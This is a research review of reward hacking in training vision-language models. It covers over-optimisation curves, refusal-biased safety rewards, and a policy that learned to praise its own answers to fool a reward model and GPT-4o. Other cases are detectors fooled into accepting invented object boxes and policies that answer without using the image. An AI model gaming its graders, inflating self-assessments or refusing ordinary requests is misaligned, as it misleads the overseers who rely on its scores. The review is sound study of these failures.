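Judges and reward models make mistakes. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, so answers that score high by mistake become more common along with the good ones. A scorer that ranks most pairs correctly on a fixed test can therefore still make a policy worse. How much worse depends on how far training goes and on what the mistakes have in common.

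### Rise and fall in text-only models

The standard measurements come from language models without image input. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters, because having people rate answers at every stage of training was too expensive. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models on the labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-N selection (sampling N answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score), and tracked the gold score.

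Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and its starting point, and let the gold score be zero at the start. The gold scores closely followed two formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and change with the size of the proxy. The first curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and the second at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. For best-of-N selection, the KL divergence is $\log N - (N-1)/N$. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, for example, the gold score peaks at 1.0 with about 150 samples, then falls to 0.95 with 1,000 and 0.66 with 60,000, although the proxy score is still rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from data up to N = 1,000, and it also predicted the results at 60,000.

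In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, the KL penalty worked like early stopping: it halted the policy sooner but did not change the gold score at any given distance from the initial policy. The decision by the GLM team and others to drop the penalty is therefore less alarming, provided they stop training in time, though Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings. Larger policies gained less from optimisation than smaller ones, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same distance.

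The gold score falls under stronger optimisation only if the proxy's errors become larger or more common among the highest-scoring answers. Random noise alone would not cause this. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, then on average half of any gain in the proxy score is also a gain in the gold score, so selecting harder never lowers the gold score. The text-only shortcuts in vision-language reward models could be the kind of error that causes a fall. If more detailed answers score higher whether or not the picture supports them, stronger optimisation produces more detail and eventually more invented detail.

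More preference data moves the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit on the average gain in true quality for a simplified model, in which the quality of answers is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, $M$ is the number of comparisons in the preference data, and $p$ is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, letting the model drift further cannot raise the limit on the gain and risks over-optimisation. When $p$ is 0.001, increasing $M$ from 300,000 to 3 million raises the largest useful $K$ from 6.4 to 8.7 but raises the largest possible gain by only 17%. In experiments with text models, a curve of this form fitted the measured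 gains very well.

Optimising an imperfect reward can make answers better at first and then worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists other possible patterns, including steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement.

Nobody appears to have traced a full curve of this kind for vision-language chat models. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of visual rewards for robots, cites earlier measurements only for language models and image generators. For chat models, there are only isolated results. Li, Wen and colleagues found that MM-Vet scores dropped when they used a standard reward model to pick the best of 64 answers, which is a mild amount of optimisation (a KL divergence of about 3.2). *ViLBench* (2025) reports the opposite pattern when vision-language models chose among GPT-4o's answers on five benchmarks. The gains grew with the number of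 candidates, though they seemed smaller for visual perception than for formal reasoning.

### A controlled experiment with images

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic multimodal study so far. The team trained Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. Qwen3.5-397B, a larger model from the same developer, labelled each request as benign, risky or ambiguous and wrote a reference response, which was a helpful answer for a benign request, a short refusal for a risky one, and an answer with a brief safety note for an ambiguous one. After supervised training on 2,439 examples, the team trained the models with GRPO on either 649 benign and risky requests or 906 requests that also included ambiguous ones.

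The team compared three rewards that use progressively more information. The outcome-only reward checks whether the response contains a refusal phrase and compares this with the risk label. The answer-aware reward adds points for words shared with the reference response. The evidence-aware reward also compares the response with a list of things visible in the image, which Qwen3.5-397B wrote in advance.

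| Request | Outcome-only: refuse | Outcome-only: answer | Answer-aware: refuse | Answer-aware: answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 | +1.0 | −1.25 |
| Benign | −1.5 | +1.5 | −0.75 | +0.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 | −0.1 | +0.25 |

Every response also loses 0.01 points per word, loses 0.3 if it is very repetitive, and gains 0.1 if it has more than five words.

The outcome-only reward favours refusal by design. The policy does not receive the risk label, so it has to guess. If it thinks a request is risky with probability $p$, refusing has the higher expected reward when

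$$3p - 1.5(1-p) > -3p + 1.5(1-p), \quad\text{that is, when } p > \tfrac13.$$

About 36% of the 649 training requests were risky. A policy that couldn't tell risky requests from benign ones would therefore score highest by refusing them all. On a benign request, any sentence without a refusal phrase gets full marks, even if it is unrelated to the image. A careful 100-word answer loses a full point for its length.

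The answer-aware reward closes much of this gap by adding up to 3 points for covering the reference:

$$k(y) = 3\sqrt{\frac{\text{reference words that appear in the response}}{\text{all words in the reference}}}$$

Suppose the reference for the dog photo is "The dog is lying on a green sofa." An answer that repeats this sentence scores 3.52 in total. Adding "with a red ball beside its front paws" lowers the score to 3.44, entirely because of the penalty for eight extra words. "A green sofa" is just as true, but it contains only three of the eight reference words and scores about 2.3.

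The evidence-aware reward does react to the ball. It adds up to 0.75 points for mentioning items on the evidence list and subtracts up to 1.6 for content words that appear in neither the list nor the reference. If five of the nine content words in the longer answer are missing from both, the answer loses 0.89 points. The penalty would be the same if the ball were real but the list had left it out. Because the check only matches words, "There is no dog on the sofa" would earn evidence points for "dog" and "sofa".

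### Counting the failures

The final grader was Qwen3-VL-235B, which received the image, the request, the risk label and the reference. Yao and colleagues define four measures from its grades. The Reward Hacking Rate (RHR) is the share of the trained policy's responses that the grader labels as hacking. The Newly Rewarded Failure Rate (NRFR) is the same share among the cases where the training reward $r$ is higher for the trained policy's response than for the supervised model's:

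$$\text{NRFR} = \Pr\big[\text{hacking} \mid r(y_{\text{RL}}) > r(y_{\text{SFT}})\big]$$

For the other two metrics, the grader scores both responses from 0 to 10. The Reward-Oracle Gap (ROG) is the average change in score from the supervised model to the trained one, so a negative value means training made responses worse on average. The Worse Rate (WR) is the share of responses whose score fell.

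An NRFR above the RHR shows that hacking is concentrated where the reward rose, but it doesn't establish the team's claim that reinforcement learning creates failures rather than merely inheriting them. If 40 of 100 responses are hacking, and the reward rose on 60 of the 100, including 30 of those 40, the NRFR is 50% and the RHR is 40%. Yet all 30 could be refusals that the supervised model also gave, in slightly longer words. Counting new failures requires finding the cases where the supervised response was acceptable and the trained one was not. The ROG and WR are better evidence of damage because they compare the two responses directly.

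They have their own weakness, because the grader always read the supervised model's response first and the prompt identified which model wrote each response. This affects comparisons between rewards less, since the setup was the same for every reward.

Yao and colleagues describe three ways of hacking: refusing too much, inventing visual evidence or mentioning it only superficially, and collapsing into a fixed template. The grader's instructions for labelling a safety response as hacking cover irrelevant answers, needless refusals, templates and excessive caution, but not invented visual details. The RHR on the safety task therefore reflects refusal much more than whether the policy described the picture truthfully.

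### Better rewards and larger models

These are the results on the 320 benign and risky test requests. The first three rows give percentages, as does the last.

| Reward | Measure | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome-only | RHR | 42.6 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 18.3 |
| Answer-aware | RHR | 25.5 | 16.6 | 14.5 | 11.9 |
| Evidence-aware, keywords | RHR | 27.7 | 20.0 | 17.2 | 14.1 |
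| Answer-aware | ROG | +0.21 | +0.48 | +0.01 | +0.22 |
| Answer-aware | WR | 40.0 | 35.3 | 41.7 | 26.4 |

With the outcome-only reward, the 2B model's reward rose throughout training while its graded quality steadily fell, ending 0.98 points below the supervised model. The decline began immediately, without the initial improvement that Gao and colleagues found in text models. The 32B model also ended up worse, by 0.64 points.

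Larger models hacked the reward less, but most of the improvement came between 2B and 8B. The later drop from 19.1% to 18.3% is about three responses. A better reward reduced hacking at every size, and the 4B model with the answer-aware reward had a lower RHR than the 32B model with the outcome-only reward.

The RHR also misses many of the 32B model's responses that got worse under the outcome-only reward. The grader labelled 18.3% of the model's responses as hacking but scored 54.9% of them below the supervised model's, so more than a third got worse without counting as hacking. The length penalty may be responsible, because this reward deducts a little for every word and gives nothing for useful content.

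The WR is also hard to interpret because it counts a loss of half a point the same as a loss of eight. With the answer-aware reward, 41.7% of the 8B model's responses got worse while the average score hardly changed. Comparing two equally good models would also show many small losses, and without knowing how many, it is hard to tell how much harm a WR of 26.4% represents.

Part of the answer-aware reward's advantage may also be circular. The reward teaches the policy to use the words that Qwen3.5-397B tends to use, and the grader then compares the responses with references written by the same model, although the test requests differ from the training requests. The improvement is probably real, since a policy that matches a helpful reference has to stop refusing, but the size of the improvement is less certain.

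Ambiguous requests raised the hacking rate. With the outcome-only reward, it rose from 42.6% to 48.1% for the 2B model and from 33.2% to 39.3% for the 4B model. With the answer-aware reward, it rose from 11.9% to 15.8% for the 32B model. The larger test set mixes 182 ambiguous requests with 330 clear ones, so its averages understate the effect of ambiguity. If the 2B model's rate on the clear requests stayed at 42.6%, its rate on the ambiguous ones was about 58%.

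Yao and colleagues attribute the rise in the refusal rate to the design of the reward, not the difficulty of the requests. They are plainly right about the outcome-only reward, which gives 2.0 points for refusing an ambiguous request and 0.5 for answering it. But the refusal rate also rose under the answer-aware reward, which slightly favours answering, and difficulty may well explain some of that increase.

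### Resistance or slow learning

One comparison of training algorithms used a deliberately absurd reward that ignores the request. The exact sentence "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request" earns 5 points. Other responses with "sorry" or "cannot" earn 1, and everything else gets −1, with further deductions for length.

| Algorithm | RHR at 2B | RHR at 8B | Benign requests answered worse, 8B |
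| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 48–53% at all sizes | 48–53% at all sizes | – |
| RLOO | 67–68% at all sizes | 67–68% at all sizes | 86.1% |
| DAPO | 67.2% | 45.5% | 73.9% |

RLOO compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers in its group, and DAPO is similar to GRPO but clips its updates differently. Yao and colleagues recommend GRPO when a reward may be unreliable. They suggest that GRPO dilutes extreme rewards because it divides by the spread of rewards in the group.

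The arithmetic supports that explanation. Suppose one of eight sampled responses is the magic sentence, which scores 5, and the other seven score −1. RLOO gives the sentence a value of +6, while GRPO gives it +2.65 and so reinforces it less than half as strongly.

But a weaker push would also slow learning from a good reward. GRPO was the slowest of the three to reach a high reward, and the experiment ran for only two passes over 500 requests, so its lower RHR may mean only that it had made less progress by the end of training. Gao and colleagues had the same difficulty comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-N selection. The two methods looked very different at equal KL divergence but much more alike at equal proxy reward. Comparing GRPO, RLOO and DAPO at equal reward would show whether any of them resists hacking or only delays it.

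### Whether a better verifier made the difference

Evidence checks that used keyword matching raised the RHR on the safety task by 2.2 to 3.4 points at every model size. On a second task, chart question answering, Qwen3-VL-235B instead checked whether each response fitted the image, and the RHR fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues conclude that visual evidence in a reward helps only if the verifier is reliable, and that an unreliable check does harm.

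This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The task changed along with the verifier, although the team writes that only the verifier changed. Chart questions have definite answers and start with a lower hacking rate, and refusal matters much less for them. The keyword version also has separate terms for evidence and hallucination, which the judge version replaces with a single grade. The experiment still needs runs with a model judge on the safety task and keyword matching on the charts.

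A second problem is that, on the charts, Qwen3-VL-235B both supplied part of the training reward and graded the result. If it misreads a bar, it rewards the policy for the same misreading and later passes the answer. Some of the fall from 10.0% to 8.5% could come from the policy learning what this model accepts. Using different instructions for the two roles helps a little, but a grader from another model family or a sample of human ratings would help more.

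The differences are also small. On the clear safety requests, 2.2 percentage points is seven responses out of 320. Chance is a less likely explanation because the difference is in the same direction at all four model sizes, though all four were tested on the same requests and scored by the same grader. The largest gap is for the 2B model on the set with ambiguous requests, 36.7% against 30.6%, or about 31 responses out of 512.

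A Qwen model graded Qwen policies against references by another Qwen model, and no person rated the responses. Such grades can differ from human ones. In *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese*, two automatic safety judges agreed with people at a Cohen's kappa of 0.45 to 0.55 when they had reference answers and 0.20 to 0.30 when they did not, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. People agreed with each other considerably better. Yao and colleagues gave their grader references, so the higher range is the closer comparison, but they used a different judge and language.

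A verifier can be accurate on a fixed test and still be unreliable in training. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes a small model trained to check answers to text-only maths problems. It did well on fixed tests, but after about 450 steps of policy training its rewards diverged from GPT-4o's assessment, the policy's accuracy dropped, and training eventually collapsed. Neither a simple rule-based verifier nor the same model before it was trained to check answers caused these problems.

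### Learned and deployed rewards

The rewards in the experiment by Yao and colleagues are all automatic formulas or model grades, and none comes from human preferences. Zhou, Ji and colleagues (2025) provide evidence on learned preference rewards in *Generative RLHF-V*. They trained a vision-language model to compare two answers in writing and score both, rewarding it for scoring the preferred answer higher. To train a policy, they compared each sampled answer with all the others in its group and used its average score as the reward.

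When the policy and its reward model were trained for five passes over the data instead of the usual two, the policy began to praise its own answers. Asked to name a famous sight in a photo, it identified Diamond Head in Hawaii, described it, and added that its answer "meets the highest standards of accuracy and completeness". The praise raised its scores from both the reward model and GPT-4o, which graded the answers on two benchmarks and repeated the praise in its assessments. Once the praise was removed by hand, the answers scored below those of a normally trained policy.

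Zhou, Ji and colleagues suspect that overtraining weakened the reward model's ability to read text in images, so that it relied on the answer's description of itself, but they did not test this. The trick needs no picture, so it could also work on a text-only judge. Its success with GPT-4o is more worrying, because it means a policy that has learned to exploit one judge can also score very well with another that played no part in its training.

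Ordinary training had mixed results as well. The team trained four Qwen policies, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, using GRPO and standard reward models that output a single score. Every policy gained more than 17 points on MM-SafetyBench, a safety test, but lost 1.5 to 3.5 points on MM-Vet, possibly because it became more cautious. The MM-Vet drops are modest, but they happened without deliberate overtraining.

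A reward can also fail when it is calculated from correct human annotations, without a reward model. *VLM-R1* (2025) describes training Qwen2.5-VL-3B to draw boxes around named objects in images. The reward was mean average precision (mAP), the usual measure for this task, which combines whether a model finds the objects with whether its boxes are right. The standard software for calculating mAP leaves out any category that has no annotated object in the image. If the model is asked to find a dog, a sofa and a ball in a photo with no ball, drawing a box around an imaginary ball does not lower the reward.

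The policy learned to report almost everything it was asked about, often several times. Its answers grew much longer, especially without a KL penalty. The final test prompted for 80 categories at once and did count false boxes.

| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | mAP | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 14.2 | 56.1 |
| Trained with mAP as the reward | 11.8 | 46.0 |
| Trained with mAP and a penalty for extra boxes | 21.1 | 67.3 |

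When the model reports more objects than are annotated, the penalty multiplies the reward by the number of annotated objects divided by the number reported. For the photo of the dog, two real objects and one imaginary one give a factor of 2/3. This is the clearest case of reward hacking in the multimodal literature so far, because the loophole is known, the damage shows up on an independent measure, and closing the loophole reversed the damage. The loophole also led the model to invent objects, like the red ball, under a reward that most people would call verifiable.

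In large training runs, a bad verifier for one task can also damage performance on others. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* describes training on many tasks at once, with a carefully tuned verifier for science and maths problems and poorly tuned ones for two groups of general image questions. On questions about single images, the policy's reward rose but its accuracy did not. On questions about several images, the policy found answers that repeatedly fooled the verifier. After about 150 steps, the science and maths reward stopped rising and benchmark scores in those subjects dropped sharply, even though their own verifier was sound. The paper attributes this to the multi-image reward, but the run included two weak verifiers whose effects are hard to separate.

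In pilot experiments, the verifier that passed a vague answer to counting questions also accepted "a velocity very close to the speed of light" as the answer to a relativity question. In response, the team used separate checks for each kind of task, tested those checks on typical model outputs, and required the model to mark its final answer so that the verifier compares only that part.

### When the right answer is unclear

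In most of these cases, what the reward should have favoured is obvious. For example, a model should not draw boxes around balls that are not in the image. The right behaviour is harder to define for refusals, because reasonable people disagree about which requests a model should decline, and the risk may depend on the image and the text together.

The question "Should I drink this?" is trivial when the photo shows a glass of water and dangerous when it shows a bottle of bleach. The best response to the bleach is probably "No, that is bleach, and it could kill you." If the request is labelled "risky", the outcome-only reward gives that response −3 points because it contains no refusal phrase. "I'm sorry, I cannot assist" gets +3, so the reward would train the policy to withhold the warning.

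*VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 8,187 image-and-text requests built around such combinations, including borderline ones. Models that recognise more than 90% of clear risks in a single image or text get only 20% to 55% right when the risk depends on both, according to a summary by Promptfoo, a company whose testing software uses the dataset. Yao and colleagues note that in 34% of the errors on combined requests, the model had classified the image and the text correctly on their own. Neither better image perception alone nor a reward that checks the image and text separately would fix those errors.

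A model can also score well on safety without combining the image and the text. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) warn in *CSR-Bench* that safe behaviour may rest on shortcuts from the image alone or the text alone. In many older safety tests, the wording of a request reveals the risk. *MSTS* (2025), the source of about a third of the clear test requests that Yao and colleagues used, describes open models as often "safe by accident" because they give a harmless response after misunderstanding the request. A reward based only on whether the outcome was harmless would reinforce the misunderstanding. Running the trained policies on the safety requests with the images removed would show how far their refusals depend on the images.

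Even when a model understands a request, its response depends on how cautious it is. Palaskar and colleagues found that changing Gemini 1.5's instructions reduced its refusals of borderline requests from 62.4% to 10.4%, but also reduced its refusals of unsafe requests from 90.8% to 53.9%. The signal-detection formulas that separate a judge's sensitivity from its strictness apply here too, and they suggest that the new instructions mainly changed Gemini's threshold for refusing. Its readiness to refuse fell from 0.82 to −0.58, while its ability to tell unsafe from borderline requests, $d'$, rose somewhat, from 1.01 to 1.36 on the same scale.

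Which setting is better depends on how bad each mistake is. With equal numbers of unsafe and borderline requests, the stricter setting is better if answering an unsafe request is more than about 1.4 times as bad as refusing a borderline one. A developer who writes a reward has to choose such a ratio, even if nobody discusses it. The outcome-only reward sets it at 2 to 1 for risky and benign requests, and favours refusal for everything in between.

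Besides answering fully or refusing, a model can help with the harmless part of a request and warn about the rest. *DUAL-Bench* (Ren, Nakov and Naseem, 2025) calls this safe completion and tests whether models can do it. Yao and colleagues report that the models managed it less than 13% of the time. Their own reference answers to ambiguous requests are similar, giving an answer and then a brief safety note. The grader therefore counts a flat refusal of an ambiguous request as hacking largely because Qwen3.5-397B, following a short prompt, wrote a reference that answers it. If the prompt had asked for refusals instead, the same policy would have had a lower hacking rate.

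## When training teaches a model to stop using the picture

A reward can steer a policy away from the image even when the scorer makes no mistakes. If a question has a known answer, a rule can check the final answer almost perfectly, but it gives the same reward whether the policy found the answer in the picture or guessed it from the wording. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues call this perception bypass. It resembles the text-only shortcuts that reward models learn from preference labels, but here the policy learns the shortcut, and the labels may all be correct.

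### Why a reward for the final answer permits guessing

Suppose many training questions ask what an animal in a photo is lying on, and the answer is "sofa" 60% of the time. A policy that always answers "sofa" earns an average reward of 0.6, while one that checks the photo and is right 90% of the time earns 0.9. The incentive to use the picture is only the 0.3 difference, and it disappears for a policy that misreads 40% of the photos.

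GRPO learns only from groups that contain both better and worse answers. If each sampled answer is right with probability $p$, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, give the chance that a group of $G$ answers contains both right and wrong ones:

$$P_{\text{mixed}} = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

If each group has five answers and guesses are right 60% of the time, about 91% of groups contain both right and wrong answers, so guessing provides plenty to learn from. If the question's wording gives away almost nothing and guesses are right 0.3% of the time, only 1.5% of groups contain both.

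Models can guess the answers to many visual questions without seeing the picture. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on six visual benchmarks without the images or videos, and the models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy on average. The team also trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on the training questions of ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark. On the held-out test, it beat every frontier model and outperformed radiologists by more than 10% on average. A policy rewarded for correct answers on those training questions could learn the same text patterns.

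Part of the 70–80% is luck, since random guessing on four options is right a quarter of the time. Ye and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the chance score from accuracy with and without the image before dividing. For an untrained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, this lowers the share of accuracy that remains without the image from 83% to 27% on BLINK, a test of visual perception, but only from 85% to 66% on multiple-choice questions from MathVerse, a set of maths problems with diagrams.

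### Blank-image tests of trained policies

In *Thinking with Deltas*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 39,000 questions with either GRPO or DAPO, then replaced the test images with black or white ones, or removed them. The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks, mostly in mathematics. Before this training, the model scored 43.0 with the images.

| Training | Real image | Blank image | No image |
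| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 62.0 | 59.8 | 58.3 |
| DAPO | 55.8 | 55.4 | 56.3 |

The GRPO policy kept 94% of its accuracy without images, and the DAPO policy did slightly better without them. Gao and colleagues conclude that the reward had turned both into "blind reasoners".

This comparison lacks a blank-image score for the untrained model, so it cannot show that training caused the problem. The closest substitute is a test that hid random patches of each image, which lowered the untrained model's accuracy from 42.9 to 27.5. The drop suggests that the untrained model relied on the images more than the trained policies did, although a partly hidden diagram may mislead a model in ways that a blank image doesn't.

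One published example is also odd. The task is to count the items in a bar chart that sold fewer than five units in at least one shop. Given a blank image, the policy lists sales for four items that exactly match the numbers it reads from the real chart, yet Gao and colleagues call them hallucinated. The policy could not have guessed eight bar heights from the wording, so it may have memorised this public test question, or the image may not have been fully removed. Gemini-3-Pro may also have introduced the error when it shortened the transcripts for publication.

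The results also conflict with those of Ye and colleagues on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems. Gao and colleagues' GRPO policy dropped only from a score of 40.2% to 37.8% with blank images, while Ye and colleagues' 3B GRPO policy dropped from about 41% to 11% with grey ones. The studies differ in model size and training data, among other things, and it is unclear which difference matters.

Gao and colleagues add terms to the GRPO objective to make the policy depend on the image. These terms favour a large KL divergence between the policy's outputs for the original image and for a copy with hidden patches, and a small one between its outputs for the original and for a copy with added noise. This raised average accuracy from 62.0 to 65.2 on the six benchmarks and from 70.4 to 76.4 on four medical ones.

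The first term rewards a change in the output whether or not the hidden patches matter. If only the wall behind the dog is hidden, "A green sofa" is still the right answer, but the policy earns reward for giving it a lower probability. The blank-image results cover only GRPO and DAPO, so the evidence for the remedy is limited to higher accuracy and doesn't show that the model relies more on the image.

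A model could also say that the picture is missing. Without special instructions, the frontier models that Asadi and colleagues tested confidently described missing images more than 60% of the time. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes training 10 base models to decline when the image is blank or belongs to another question. The share of such cases in which they answered anyway fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. The trained models never answered when the image was blank, but they sometimes did when it was a wrong image from the right field. They also declined to answer some questions with valid images. This training makes a missing image much less dangerous, but a policy can still guess when the right image is there.

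### Learning without images

To find out what training itself contributes, Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on Geometry3K for 100 GRPO steps under four conditions, giving it the questions with the real image, a caption, no image or a plain grey canvas. The gains below are in percentage points over the untrained model, which scored 17.5% with real test images and 9.0% with grey ones.

| Training input | Gain with real test images | Gain with grey test images |
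| --- | --- | --- |
| Real image | 23.8 | 1.9 |
| Caption | 17.1 | 2.4 |
| No image | 13.7 | 1.5 |
| Grey canvas | 12.5 | 1.4 |

Training on grey canvases produced about half the gain of training on real images, and 78% for the 7B model. But the gains nearly vanished when the test images were grey too. The 3B model had improved at solving problems with pictures without learning from any, so a policy can need the image at test time even if training taught it nothing about using images. *SeePhys Pro* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in physics. Training with every image masked still raised accuracy on unmasked tests, and the paper's controls suggest that the gain likely came from leftover wording and regularities in the dataset.

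More specific tests show which skills improved. Ye and colleagues made pairs of images in which the same question has different answers, and counted a pair only if the model got both right, so a model that ignores the image scores zero. Accuracy at reading the value of a marked point rose by 14.3 points after training on real images and 13.8 after training on grey ones. Accuracy at finding a named point in a plot barely changed with real images (+1.8) and fell slightly with grey ones (−2.8).

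One visual skill declined during longer training. In two 400-step runs with real images, accuracy on Geometry3K rose from 17.5% to 43.6% and 45.3%, while accuracy at finding named points fell from 45.5% to about 41%. This decline would not have been visible from the benchmark score alone. These runs also trained the vision encoder and differed from the shorter ones in their data filter and reward, so the cause is uncertain.

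Ye and colleagues then kept a standard reward for correctness and format but changed the questions. They generated plots of labelled points and asked, for example, for the x-coordinate of the lowest point. Guesses without the image succeeded 0.3% of the time. After 100 training steps, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on plots more crowded than any in training rose from 42.5% to 87.5%. Training with real images produced most of this improvement within 30 steps, while 30 steps on grey canvases produced essentially none. The vision encoder was frozen, so the language model must have learned to make better use of the visual tokens it already received.

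Another run kept the images and added captions from which the policy could often read the answer. The policy earned almost full reward for correctness, yet its accuracy without captions rose by only 12.0 points, compared with 32.3 after training without captions. Both runs used the same reward, but the captions made the image less necessary for earning it.

These plots are far simpler than photographs, and training on them alone lowered accuracy on ordinary questions from 50.9% to 41.9%. Training on a mixture that was one-third plots avoided that loss and kept over 80% of the gain on the plots.

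### Long reasoning that loses track of the image

A model may also rely on the image less as it writes. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, interrupted three 7B reasoning models partway through their reasoning and asked for an immediate answer. Accuracy rose at first with more reasoning, then levelled off or fell. On MMStar and HallusionBench, two tests that depend heavily on visual detail, it ended more than 2% below its peak.

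GPT-5 classified the mistakes of one of the models, Vision-R1, and attributed 55.23% to misreading the image and 33.05% to faulty logic. Tian and colleagues report that stopping earlier could have corrected 32.35% of the perception errors. This figure is generous because it counts an error as correctable if any one of several early stops gives the right answer. Five independent random guesses among four options would include the right one 76% of the time. Guesses from the same chain of reasoning are not independent, but some of these corrections are probably luck.

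The share of the model's attention that goes to visual tokens also falls as the text grows, which Tian and colleagues call visual forgetting. Some of that fall is inevitable, because a fixed total of attention is spread over more tokens. Showing the image again at four points in the reasoning raised accuracy by around 1.5%, which is better evidence than the falling share that the model was losing information from the image. Directly rewarding attention to the image raised average accuracy only from 51.6 to 51.8.

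In the most direct test, Qwen2.5-VL-7B judged short claims about the picture, half of them false, at different points in its reasoning. Its accuracy fell towards 50%, the level of guessing, as the reasoning went on. The test was run before any of the team's reinforcement learning, so a final-answer reward cannot be the only cause of forgetting the picture, though such a reward does little to discourage it.

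Their remedy, VAPO, uses such claims in training. GPT-5 writes 20 claims per image without seeing the question, and the policy judges them at random points in its own reasoning. For the dog photo, one might be "The dog is on a green sofa" and another "A red ball lies by its paws". The reward is

$$R = R_{\text{acc}} + R_{\text{format}} + 0.1\cdot\mathbf{1}[R_{\text{acc}}=1]\cdot R_{\text{perc}},$$

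where $R_{\text{perc}}$ is the weighted share of claims judged correctly. A claim at the end of the reasoning counts about 4.5 times as much as one at the start. The bonus applies only when the final answer is right, because otherwise the policy could earn it by hardly reasoning at all.

VAPO averaged 55.9 accuracy on ten benchmarks, against 51.5 for GRPO trained on the same data. It also beat Vision-R1, which had about five times as much training data, by 51.1 to 49.1 on mathematics and 63.1 to 59.9 on general tests. With the newer Qwen3-VL-8B, VAPO reached 68.8 on six benchmarks, against 64.9 for GRPO. The extra data alone doesn't explain the gain. In a smaller experiment, turning the claims into ordinary training questions raised accuracy only from 49.0 to 49.3, while using them in VAPO raised it to 51.0.

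However, the bonus rewards the ability to check the picture, whether or not the policy uses what it finds. A policy could judge every claim about the dog correctly and still guess "sofa" from the wording. *Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?* (2026) takes a similar approach and computes a separate training signal for perception from answers to a checklist.

### A case study with shuffled video

*When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?* (Xu, 2026) tracks this kind of failure step by step during training. Xu trained Qwen3-VL-8B on multiple-choice questions about videos with a GRPO-style algorithm, then tested it on 640 separate five-option questions about the order or progress of events. The model answered each question twice, once with the normal video and once with its frames shuffled. The visual-hacking score (VHS) is the share of answers that stay the same, so a high score is meant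 to show that the model isn't following the video.

With an ordinary reward, the score stayed at about 0.77 until step 16, rose sharply between steps 16 and 24, and levelled off at 0.91. A second run with a different random seed gave nearly the same curve, but the rise amounts to only about 90 of the 640 questions. The model already kept about three-quarters of its answers before the rise, so either it hardly used the order of events to begin with or many of the questions don't require it.

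Xu then added a penalty of strength $\lambda$ for correct answers that survive shuffling. With $a = 1$ for a correct answer and $f = 1$ for the right format, the reward is

$$r = 0.9a + 0.1f - \lambda h, \qquad h = a\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{same answer after shuffling}].$$

For well-formatted answers, this gives the following rewards.

| Answer to the normal video | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=1$ | $\lambda=2$ |
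| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, changes after shuffling | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct, stays the same | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

At strength $\lambda = 1$, a correct answer that the model also gives for the shuffled video earns less than a wrong answer. The two earn the same at $\lambda = 0.9$, and the wrong answer earns more at any higher strength. At those strengths, the policy earns the most by answering correctly for the normal video and differently for the shuffled one, even if the order of the frames is irrelevant to the question.

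These are the results once each run had levelled off. The last column is the difference between the two before it.

| $\lambda$ | VHS | Accuracy | Correct and unchanged | Correct and changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.17 |

At strength 2, VHS fell by 0.43 but accuracy by only 0.27. Xu interprets this to mean that guessing had inflated accuracy, and that the penalty removed the guesses and left answers that depend on the video. That is plausible, given how much a model can score without images, but at strength 1 the two fell by almost the same amount, 0.24 and 0.21. Even at strength 2, more than two-thirds of the remaining correct answers stayed correct after shuffling, so by Xu's own measure most of them still came from a shortcut.

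The reward table offers another explanation for the lost accuracy. Between strengths 0 and 2, the share of answers that were correct and stayed the same after shuffling fell by 40 points, while the share that were correct but changed rose by 13. The other 27 points became wrong answers, which this reward scores higher than correct answers that stay the same. The penalty and VHS also use the same kind of shuffling, so the policy may simply have learned to change its answer when the frames are out of order, which would lower VHS just as much.

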